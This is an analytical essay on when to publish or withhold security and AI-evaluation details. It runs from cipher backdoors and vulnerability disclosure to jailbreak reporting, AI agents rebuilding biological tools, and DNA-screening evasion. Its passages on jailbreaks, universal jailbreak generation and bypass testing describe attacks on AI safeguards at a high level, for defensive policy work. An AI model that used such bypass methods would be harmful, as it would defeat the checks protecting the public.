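The design of AES was sound, but even this review missed that common ways of programming it could leak the key. NIST's report on the selection said that looking up values in a table was not vulnerable to timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long a computer takes. But table lookups take longer when the data isn't already in the processor's fast memory, and in 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein used this difference to recover an AES key from a server's response times.

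AES also does not prove that secret designers produce bad ciphers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret and declassified it in June 1998. Academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, which left very little safety margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. A large agency may have enough expert reviewers of its own, but few companies do.

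### TETRA: secret radio ciphers

Police forces, ambulance services and other organisations in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a digital radio standard that ETSI introduced in the 1990s. ETSI published most of the specification but kept the ciphers secret, and manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them.

The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and announced its findings in July 2023. One of them, TEA1, is meant largely for commercial users and export, and officially has an 80-bit key. Midnight Blue found a step that reduces the key to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer can try every possible key in about a minute. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 500 million years.

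Midnight Blue called the step a back door. ETSI rejected the term and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Whatever the intention, customers could not tell from the advertised key length that TEA1 offered so little protection. Midnight Blue found no comparable weakness in TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services, which was just as secret. Because both ciphers were secret, buyers could not tell the strong one from the weak one.

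The ciphers stayed out of public view for more than 20 years, but that is weak evidence that secrecy protected them. Someone who records radio traffic and decrypts it leaves no trace, so nobody can say how many others had already found the weakness. In Swire's terms, an attacker with one radio could study it indefinitely, and anything learned from it would work on every network using the same cipher. The defenders were slow to adapt because an organisation may have thousands of radios, some of which need new hardware. This made a hidden weakness especially damaging once somebody exposed it.

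Another flaw affected all the TETRA ciphers. The encryption depends on the network's broadcast time, but the radios do not check that it is genuine, so an attacker can trick them into reusing old encryption. ETSI's published specification describes how the ciphers use the time, so outsiders could have found this flaw years earlier without extracting the secret ciphers, but apparently nobody reported it.

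Secrecy was more useful after the discovery, when it had a purpose and an end date, unlike the original secrecy. Midnight Blue reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021, then waited about a year and a half before announcing them. Manufacturers used the time to prepare updates, and operators could add further encryption.

In November 2023, ETSI announced that it would publish the ciphers, and it has since done so. But other parts of a system can stay secret even when its cipher is public. In August 2025, Midnight Blue reported on an optional extra layer of encryption that some TETRA users add, which an industry association had specified separately from ETSI's standard. One version used AES with a 128-bit key but reduced its effective strength to 56 bits, so a buyer who heard only that the product used AES would have been misled.

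### Dual_EC_DRBG: a published standard under suspicion

Ciphers need keys that nobody can guess, so they depend on a source of random numbers. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, was much slower than the others, and cryptographers had already found that its output was slightly biased. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and NIST did not explain in the standard where they came from.

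In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why that mattered. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output, and *P* by *s* to produce its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *d* × *Q*. The generator holds back 16 bits of its output, so this person tries all 65,536 possibilities to reconstruct *s* × *Q*, and then multiplies by *d*:

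*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

That reveals the next secret number, and therefore all the generator's output until it receives fresh random input. Without *d*, the calculation is believed to be impossible in practice. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had kept *d*, and nobody could prove it from the standard alone.

The warning came 14 months after publication, a good result for open review, but it did not stop people from using the generator. RSA Security had made it the default in one of its products. NIST advised against it only in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had weakened a standard. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator its default. The company denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. NIST removed it from its draft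 guidance in 2014.

A back door like this would follow Kerckhoffs's principle, because everyone could read the design and its owner would need to hide only one number. Publishing the design gives users little protection, since reviewers can show that such a number might exist but can't find it. The practical remedy is to make designers show how they chose their constants, for example by deriving them from the digits of pi, which leaves little room to plant a back door.

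A breach at the network equipment maker Juniper is evidence that the risk was real. In December 2015, the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers showed that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of *Q* in 2012. An intruder who knew the number behind the new *Q* could have decrypted traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

### Publishing flaws, and when to wait

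Most software is less carefully reviewed than AES. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, is open source, but its small team had little money and only one full-time developer when researchers announced the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014. The flaw let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and sometimes keys. It had been in released code for two years, where anyone could have found it, but too few qualified people had looked.

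Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. In the 1990s, many security researchers favoured full disclosure, which means publishing the details at once. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000) explains that software vendors had a notoriously bad record of dealing with reports, though by then some professionals had begun to challenge full disclosure openly. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them.

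Trying to silence researchers can draw more attention to their findings. In February 2003, Citibank sought an injunction to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing cash machine weaknesses that had come up in a trial. They published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Most of the industry now accepts coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a compromise. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, adopted a normal deadline of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's, has used 90 days since 2014. Without a deadline, a vendor may waste the time. Anderson recalls that one vendor spent all nine months he gave it arguing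 about which department was to blame.

The threat of publication seems to speed up repairs. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix its findings in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. That drop is encouraging, but there was no comparison group without a disclosure deadline.

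Disclosure also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks that followed full disclosure of a flaw with attacks that followed limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. According to an LSE summary of what seems to be the same study, the total number of attacks was about the same because attackers also gave up sooner. They probably did so because defenders installed countermeasures faster. An organisation that patches within days might therefore gain from full disclosure, but one that takes months would face attacks before it was ready.

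In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2004) used vulnerability databases to examine whether looking for flaws is worthwhile at all. Anderson summarises the finding as a very low rate of depletion, meaning that each discovery barely reduces the number of flaws left. If so, publishing and fixing one flaw hardly protects people who install the patch, but makes it easy to attack people who don't. Later evidence is a little more hopeful. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter studied 7.5 years of the OpenBSD operating system and found that reports of flaws in its original code did become less frequent, though slowly. Half of those flaws lasted at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers take unusual care over security, so other software may improve more slowly.

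Publishing a fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for a flaw that the NSA had been using in secret. The agency's attack tool leaked in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world. Many victims had still not installed the patch.

A longer period of secrecy can be reasonable where repair is slow, as with radios. The risk depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 secret software flaws estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using other data, estimated that year that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered a year. At those rates, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during an 18-month delay like Midnight Blue's is about 8% at the low end and 28% at the high end.

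Both estimates count only known rediscoveries, so the true risk is probably higher. A finder who agrees to wait should therefore ask the vendor for a repair schedule and publish sooner if the repairs stop or attacks begin.

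## Deciding which parts of an AI assurance framework to publish

Security engineers came to favour disclosure in large part because a software patch ends the danger for everyone who installs it. Their advice is less useful for AI if the weaknesses that publication exposes can't be patched in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the advice applies to AI. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versices because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "responsible disclosure". Its critics replied that malicious actors could easily build their own model, that defenders needed one to study, and that secrecy protects nobody. Two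 master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe's test compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. It helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can reach everyone at a reasonable cost. Remedies for software flaws usually meet that condition, but AI misuse often exploits people's habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. A software update can't change people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, and software that detects fake voices would have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant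 fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing computer security research.

The students had a point, since a capable government could have done what they did. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that many less capable groups could not. They also say that researchers who argue that someone else will publish soon anyway should ask what decision the whole field should make.

More recent experience weakens the claim about patching. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, once they learn of it. This is compatible with Shevlane and Dafoe's earlier argument, since they expected digital systems to be the easiest to repair. How easily a weakness can be fixed depends on where it is. A company can change a model on its own servers in a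 day, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded or change people's habits, such as how they answer the telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe were also discussing research that attackers could use directly. Much of an assurance framework, such as a rule that a nurse must answer within a minute, would not help an attacker.

### Five questions and five choices

The owner of a framework should take its layers one at a time, and split a layer if its parts carry different risks. The starting assumption should be publication, so that anyone who wants secrecy has to name the harm it prevents. The owner then asks:

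1. What could an adversary do with this material that he can't do now?
2. Could he rebuild it from what is already public, and at what cost? If it would cost him a few dollars, no safety argument should depend on keeping it secret.
3. Could a developer use it to get a better score without making the system safer?
4. If it exposes a weakness, how long will it take for a repair to reach everyone at risk?
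5. Who has to read it to check the claim?

| Choice | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Nobody can name a serious gain for attackers or a way to game the test | The owner can't take it back |
| Delay | A repair is on its way and has a date | People at risk don't know about it in the meantime |
| Summarise | Readers need the finding but not the details | They have to trust whoever wrote the summary |
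| Tiered access | Some outsiders need details that would be dangerous in the wrong hands | Vetting takes work, and readers can leak |
| Classify | The details could contribute to mass harm or reveal state secrets | Very few people are in a position to find mistakes |

Publication can't be reversed, so a framework owner who is unsure what to publish can start with a summary and release more later. But withheld material tends to stay withheld unless someone is responsible for reconsidering it, so each item should have a review date and a named reviewer.

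The decision to publish usually differs by layer. Arguments and criteria rarely help an attacker, and relying parties need both to understand a claim, so the default is to publish them. For test tools, the owner should separate the software that runs and marks a test from anything that generates attacks. Publishing test items, even harmless ones, can make the test easier to game. For results, the owner should decide separately whether to publish the summary and the detailed records.

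The decision is easy for the hospitals with the appointment assistant. They can publish everything except the scripted conversations, which they hold back only to stop vendors training on them. If a test shows that the assistant misses chest pain when a patient calls it "tightness", delaying publication would only do harm, because no adversary gains from knowing about the failure and patients at other hospitals are in danger until those hospitals are told.

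### What a coding agent can rebuild

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI coding agents can rebuild a tool from its published description. The team, from AISI and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, chose three AI tools used in biology. One is a closed-source product that designs molecules, which the team left unnamed because of commercial sensitivity. The other two are ProteinMPNN, which finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures.

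Four agents, each based on a different language model, had 12 hours on a single graphics processor to build and train a substitute, without internet access. They saw either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in total. A separate computer tested the substitutes on one function of each tool and scored them as a percentage of the original's score.

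| Tool | Average score, abstract only | Average score, full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer (closed) | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The 72 attempts cost about $1,500 in total. Withholding the full paper made little difference. Without it, the agents scored 7.7 points lower on ProteinMPNN and no lower on the molecule designer.

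The high scores need some discounting. The molecule designer's score is the share of outputs that are chemically valid, and a valid molecule can still be useless. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and an AI judge found clear or suggestive signs that agents were recalling details of it in 17 of 24 attempts. The judge found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at the molecule designer, so the molecule designer result is better evidence about the effect of secrecy. One agent scored around 100% on RFdiffusion3 by looking up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero in the same 12 hours, so the time limit may explain some of the failures.

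The main caveat is that the team gave the agents training data. For the closed tool, it didn't have the maker's exact selection of compounds, so it supplied roughly a million drug-like molecules, which were good enough. An adversary would have to gather such data, which may be easy for ordinary drug-like molecules but very hard if the data is rare or restricted. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't by itself control access to what a tool can do, and they suggest more work on controlling data.

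Controlling data also has limits. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that removing hazardous material before training is an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models. This safeguard may not last if someone trains the model further.

Refusals by the coding agents gave only partial protection. Claude Fable 5 declined the task, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 accepted it and reached 97.7% on its best attempt at ProteinMPNN. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The cyber results can't establish that biology follows a similar pattern, but if it does, an open-weight model may be able to do a task next year that only closed models can do today.

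The study was about biological tools, so it is only indirectly relevant to assurance frameworks. A program that runs a test and marks the answers is usually much simpler than ProteinMPNN, and an agent could probably rebuild one from a good description, so hiding it would achieve little. Hiding the test items would still stop a vendor from memorising the answers. An agent could use a summary of the hospitals' 500 conversations to write 500 similar ones, but it couldn't recover the originals.

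### Holding back a flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker found a gap in this screening in 2023. They used AI to write alternative genetic codes for a known toxin and sent the sequences to four of these companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the screening. At a workshop that October, an official from the US National Security Council advised the team not to distribute its paper.

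The team then tested the software with more than 75,000 AI-written variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. It worked with the software's makers to patch it. The patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* was published in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop.

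The published paper explains the problem and the fix, but the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that sorts them into tiers by how hazardous they are. Applicants must say who they are and how they plan to use the material, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on its use. The arrangement allows for material to become public later, and for another trusted body to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

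Applying the five questions leads to much the same plan. The sequences could help an adversary, and the patch was fairly quick because few firms supply the software. The public needs to know that the gap existed, but only specialists need the sequences to check the claim. The case is good evidence that researchers, companies and a leading journal can agree on such an arrangement, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if the team had published everything. Even after the patch, 3% of the sequences still got through, which is a reason to keep the details private.

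Restricted access hasn't stopped further testing. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four patched tools could still recognise AI-rewritten sequences cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), which is better than the standard in the US government's screening framework. Upgrades improved the other two. Wittmann and colleagues still see an urgent need for other approaches to screening. Their team includes people from Microsoft, IBBIS and companies that make or use screening software, so the study doesn't show how well tiered access works for outsiders. To assess that, we would need IBBIS to publish how many outsiders apply, how many it turns down, and how long they wait.

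Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, through carelessness or theft, the chance that *n* readers all keep it private that year is 0.99^*n*, which is 90% for ten readers, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. So the most dangerous tier should have the fewest readers, even if this slows down checking.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from an American security non-profit, applies a similar approach to the tools themselves. It sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify users. AISI's rebuilding study, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), challenges this approach, noting that safeguards on a closed tool may fail if someone can reconstruct it from limited public information. For now, the results suggest that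 managed access still makes sense for the most complex tools and for those that depend on data outsiders can't easily get.

### Summaries that outsiders can check

Developers often publish only a summary of their tests for chemical and biological risks, and readers can't always tell what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for these tests, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and scored, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

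STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details in two ways. The first is redaction. A report has to include at least one test question with an answer, but the developer can black out most of it. The sample in the standard hides the pathogen and every step of the procedure, yet a reader can still see the kind of task, the rough length of the answer, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. The second is attestation, in which the developer gives the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no points for the omission.

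*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. At least one report fully met eight of these, another eight were only partly met, and no report met the other seven even partly. No report included a sample question, full details of how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

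Much of what the developers left out wasn't dangerous. OpenAI tested o3 on virology troubleshooting with questions that had a single correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement, and OpenAI could have explained that risk without revealing anything useful to a terrorist. Google's report left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests.

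All three people who did this assessment also helped write STREAM, although they sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. The reports came out before the standard did, so the comparison doesn't show whether STREAM improves reporting. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

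### Reporting a way round the safeguards

An outsider who finds a jailbreak faces the same choice as someone who finds a software flaw. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025, explores how far cyber security methods can help. According to Professional Security, AISI and the NCSC suggest principles for disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report a bypass, and bounty programmes, which also pay them. The principles draw on AISI's experience testing safeguards and helping to judge a public competition to break AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and the NCSC saw the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic as a potentially useful strategy.

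Many AI vendors are not ready to receive reports of flaws in their systems. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in August 2026 researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report flaws. A researcher with nowhere to report a jailbreak can only publish it, keep quiet, or email the company without knowing whether anyone will reply.

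Even fixing a jailbreak quickly may not achieve much. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. If an attacker can generate a new jailbreak whenever the last one stops working, fixing them one by one only delays the attacker briefly. The developer would do better to look for what the jailbreaks have in common. Whoever found the jailbreak can help by publicly explaining its general cause after the developer fixes it, leaving out the exact wording if it might still work on other companies' models.

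A framework that covers safeguards should require a channel for reporting bypasses, a deadline for the developer to respond, and a rule for what becomes public afterwards. For an open-weight model, the deadline does little to protect copies already in circulation, so testers have to look for bypasses before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

### The secret American review

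The clearest dispute over a secret framework is in the United States. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a process for testing AI models before release. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. The order doesn't require the group to disclose how it assesses models, and by August the White House had said it would keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a critical article in Tech Policy Press.

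There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, whatever the White House's reasons. Published tests would show hostile governments which dangerous abilities American officials can detect, and developers could train their models to pass them. De Mooy accepts that governments may review dual-use technology before release and that the benchmarks should be classified.

She proposes publishing the thresholds and classifying the tests. American export controls have worked like this for decades. The government published the key lengths and processor speeds that brought a product under the rules, so companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish which kinds of capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence applies.

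How easily developers can game a public threshold depends on what it measures. Several laws and bills use the amount of computing that went into training, often 10^26 operations. A developer can check that figure in advance, but can also stop just below it or add skills later with further training that takes little computing power. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a first screen, to be combined with tests of dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is harder to evade, because staying below it means building a less capable model or hiding what the model can do.

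The rest of her proposal is procedural. She wants a maximum review period with release by default when it ends, written reasons, a right of appeal, published criteria for early access, and annual statistics. She says that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models under unpublished criteria, and that an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. It's hard to see how an attacker could use the length of a review or the rules for an appeal, so this part of the critics' case is strong.

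Release by default is more debatable. If reviewers found a serious danger on the 29th day, De Mooy would have them invoke a defined legal authority to block the release. But she notes that taking part is voluntary and that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules, so it isn't obvious which authority they could use in time.

The Ethical Tech Project (2026) published the same five questions as De Mooy's article, on the same day. De Mooy advises the organisation and is its press contact, so the two documents count as one source.

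As of August 2026, the framework was due but not public. The US government had reportedly told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. AISI still published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills with the centre in July. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require more transparency, independent audits and security testing.

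A company could say its model had completed the review, but nobody outside would know what that meant. A relying party, such as a hospital, could cite the review in a safety case only as a sign that the government had looked at the model.

### A biology-safeguard evaluation, layer by layer

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot for university laboratories. Its filters are meant to block help with dangerous biological work and allow everything else. A group of universities writes a shared evaluation in which testers pose as users and try to get past the filters. The table shows how the group might answer the five questions.

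| Layer | Gain for an adversary | Easy to rebuild? | Can developers game it? | Repair | Who needs all of it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument: why the filters are enough | Small | Yes | Hardly | Edit the text | Everyone | Publish |
| Criteria: the highest acceptable rate of bypasses | Small | Yes | A little, by aiming just inside the limit | Next version | Everyone | Publish |
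| Test tools: a program that runs and marks the test | Small | Yes | Yes, by tuning to the marking | Days | Everyone | Publish |
| Test tools: a generator of new jailbreaks | Large | Perhaps, with effort | Yes, by blocking only its usual output | Weeks, for each new type | Developer and vetted assessors | Tiered access |
| Test items: the hazardous requests | Large | Partly | Yes | None once public | Vetted assessors | Tiered access; classify the worst |
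| Results: rates and methods | Small | No | Hardly | Not needed | Everyone | Publish a summary in the STREAM format |
| Results: records of successful bypasses | Large | Perhaps | Yes, by blocking only those examples | Days to weeks | Developer and vetted assessors | Delay the general lesson until the fix; tiered access to the records |

The group has to split two of the five layers into parts to publish and parts to withhold. If it treated "test tools" as one item, it would have to either release the jailbreak generator or withhold a harmless program that small assessors could use.

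The summary of results is less risky to publish than it looks. Suppose the filters stop 98% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98^50). He could learn from the published figure that repeated attempts are likely to work, but he could also learn that by trying. Buyers can learn more from it, because 98% sounds safe until they ask what happens after a failed attempt. If the company closes an account at the first blocked request, the attacker would need about 35 accounts for an even chance of success. The report should therefore describe how the company responds to failed attempts as well as the percentage it stops.

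Vetted assessors need enough access to do more than repeat the group's calculation. They should be able to read a random sample of the requests, check that each one is hazardous, and look for harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. A filter that refused every question about viruses would score 100% on bypasses, but it would also block a virologist's harmless questions. The group can publish the harmless requests from old rounds so any laboratory can check for this fault itself.

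The group can't release its hazardous test items after retiring them, as the hospitals can with their conversations. The hospitals only need to keep conversations secret while the test uses them, but a request that contains dangerous technical detail is still dangerous afterward. Because the public may never see the hazardous items, the group should change its outside assessors from time to time so that the same few people aren't always the only ones checking for mistakes.

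## Choosing who writes the standard and who checks the claims

The universities that test biology filters need someone to write the criteria and someone to appoint the outside assessors who apply them. One organisation could do both, but it could then change the criteria whenever it disliked a result. The criteria come first because assessors can't check a claim without them.

### Four kinds of author

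| | Government institute | Formal standards body | Open foundation | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI | ISO | Appia Foundation | Frontier Model Forum |
| Speed | Months | Usually years | Months, if members agree | Months |
| Expertise | Strong, if it can hire; may see state secrets | Broad, from many countries | Members' engineers | Developers' own staff |
| Independence | From companies, but not from ministers | Shared among many interests | Depends on who can vote | Weakest |
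| Funding | Taxes | Members' fees and sales | Members' fees | Developers |
| Legal weight | None until a law or regulator adopts the text | Highest, since laws and contracts often cite it | Mostly through contracts | Mostly through contracts |

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges facing developers of leading models. The institute is well placed to give this advice because it has tested many such models and sells none. AISI argues that state bodies can build national security information into their evaluations, which a private author usually couldn't obtain. But companies can ignore its advice, because the institute has no power to enforce it.

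Australia plans to give that power to a new regulator, which would enforce mandatory standards, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the plan, which the government announced on 10 November. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations and respond to updated rules. The government has not yet set a start date or said which models the law would cover.

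Lobbying can influence governments too. The June 2026 US order on testing models before release gives officials up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says the president delayed signing that draft after industry pushback.

Formal standards bodies are slower but involve more people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as documents that experts develop by consensus, recognised bodies approve, and committees review every few years. This process suits AI less well than it suits practices that have settled over decades. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

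An open foundation such as Appia can start sooner, but its paying members draft the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already works to identify best practices and support standards development.

Companies can agree on general principles quickly. On 4 December 2026, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace with executives from six technology companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape regulation. One of them is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Two assessors could easily disagree about what is proportionate, so someone would still have to turn the principle into criteria.

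The signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, including six governments and ten AI companies, agree to develop common technical standards and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. OpenAI, which signed, has separately proposed that national AI safety institutes work together on common benchmarks and incident severity levels. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says such standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews.

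The thirty hospitals can use different authors for different parts of the standard. They could take vocabulary and reporting formats, which change slowly, from a formal standards body, and test methods from an institute or foundation that can revise them every few months. The hospitals should set the acceptable number of missed emergencies themselves, after consulting patients, because being able to estimate how often the assistant will fail doesn't entitle engineers to decide how many failures patients should accept.

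### The proposed Standards Authority

The most ambitious industry plan is the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of its funding, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

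The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first details nine days later. Its unnamed sources said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first sought a joint arrangement with the government. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, says the White House had drafted an order for a public-private body. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

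The planners want SAFA to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. They haven't decided whether it should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but industry insiders doubt that it has enough expertise or money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The doubts may be justified, but they also help companies that would rather have their own body run the tests.

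As of early December 2026, the three companies do not seem to have announced the organisation's launch. The names discussed for its leadership include former officials from both parties and, as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the people on the list had not been approached in September, so the list is weak evidence of who would run the organisation.

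The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA also gets its money from the industry, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. SAFA, as reported, would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. A developer that disliked a finding could leave, so the comparison makes SAFA sound stronger than it would be.

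SAFA could still be useful without those powers. If hospitals and insurers refused to deal with developers that had left, leaving would be expensive. A common format for incident reports would also help outsiders even if only three companies used it, since those three build many of the most capable models.

### Capture, and who knows enough to write the rules

Capture happens when firms gain control of a rule meant to restrain them. They may weaken the rule or make it so expensive to follow that smaller rivals can't compete. A $2 million assessment would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% from one that earns $20 million.

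Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, so his motives call for some caution. But Cohere has also signed the Paris call, so he evidently objects to who writes the standards, not to having them. Early plans for SAFA give his concern some support. According to 李, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but SAFA could apply its rules to them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers might then face rules they had no part in writing.

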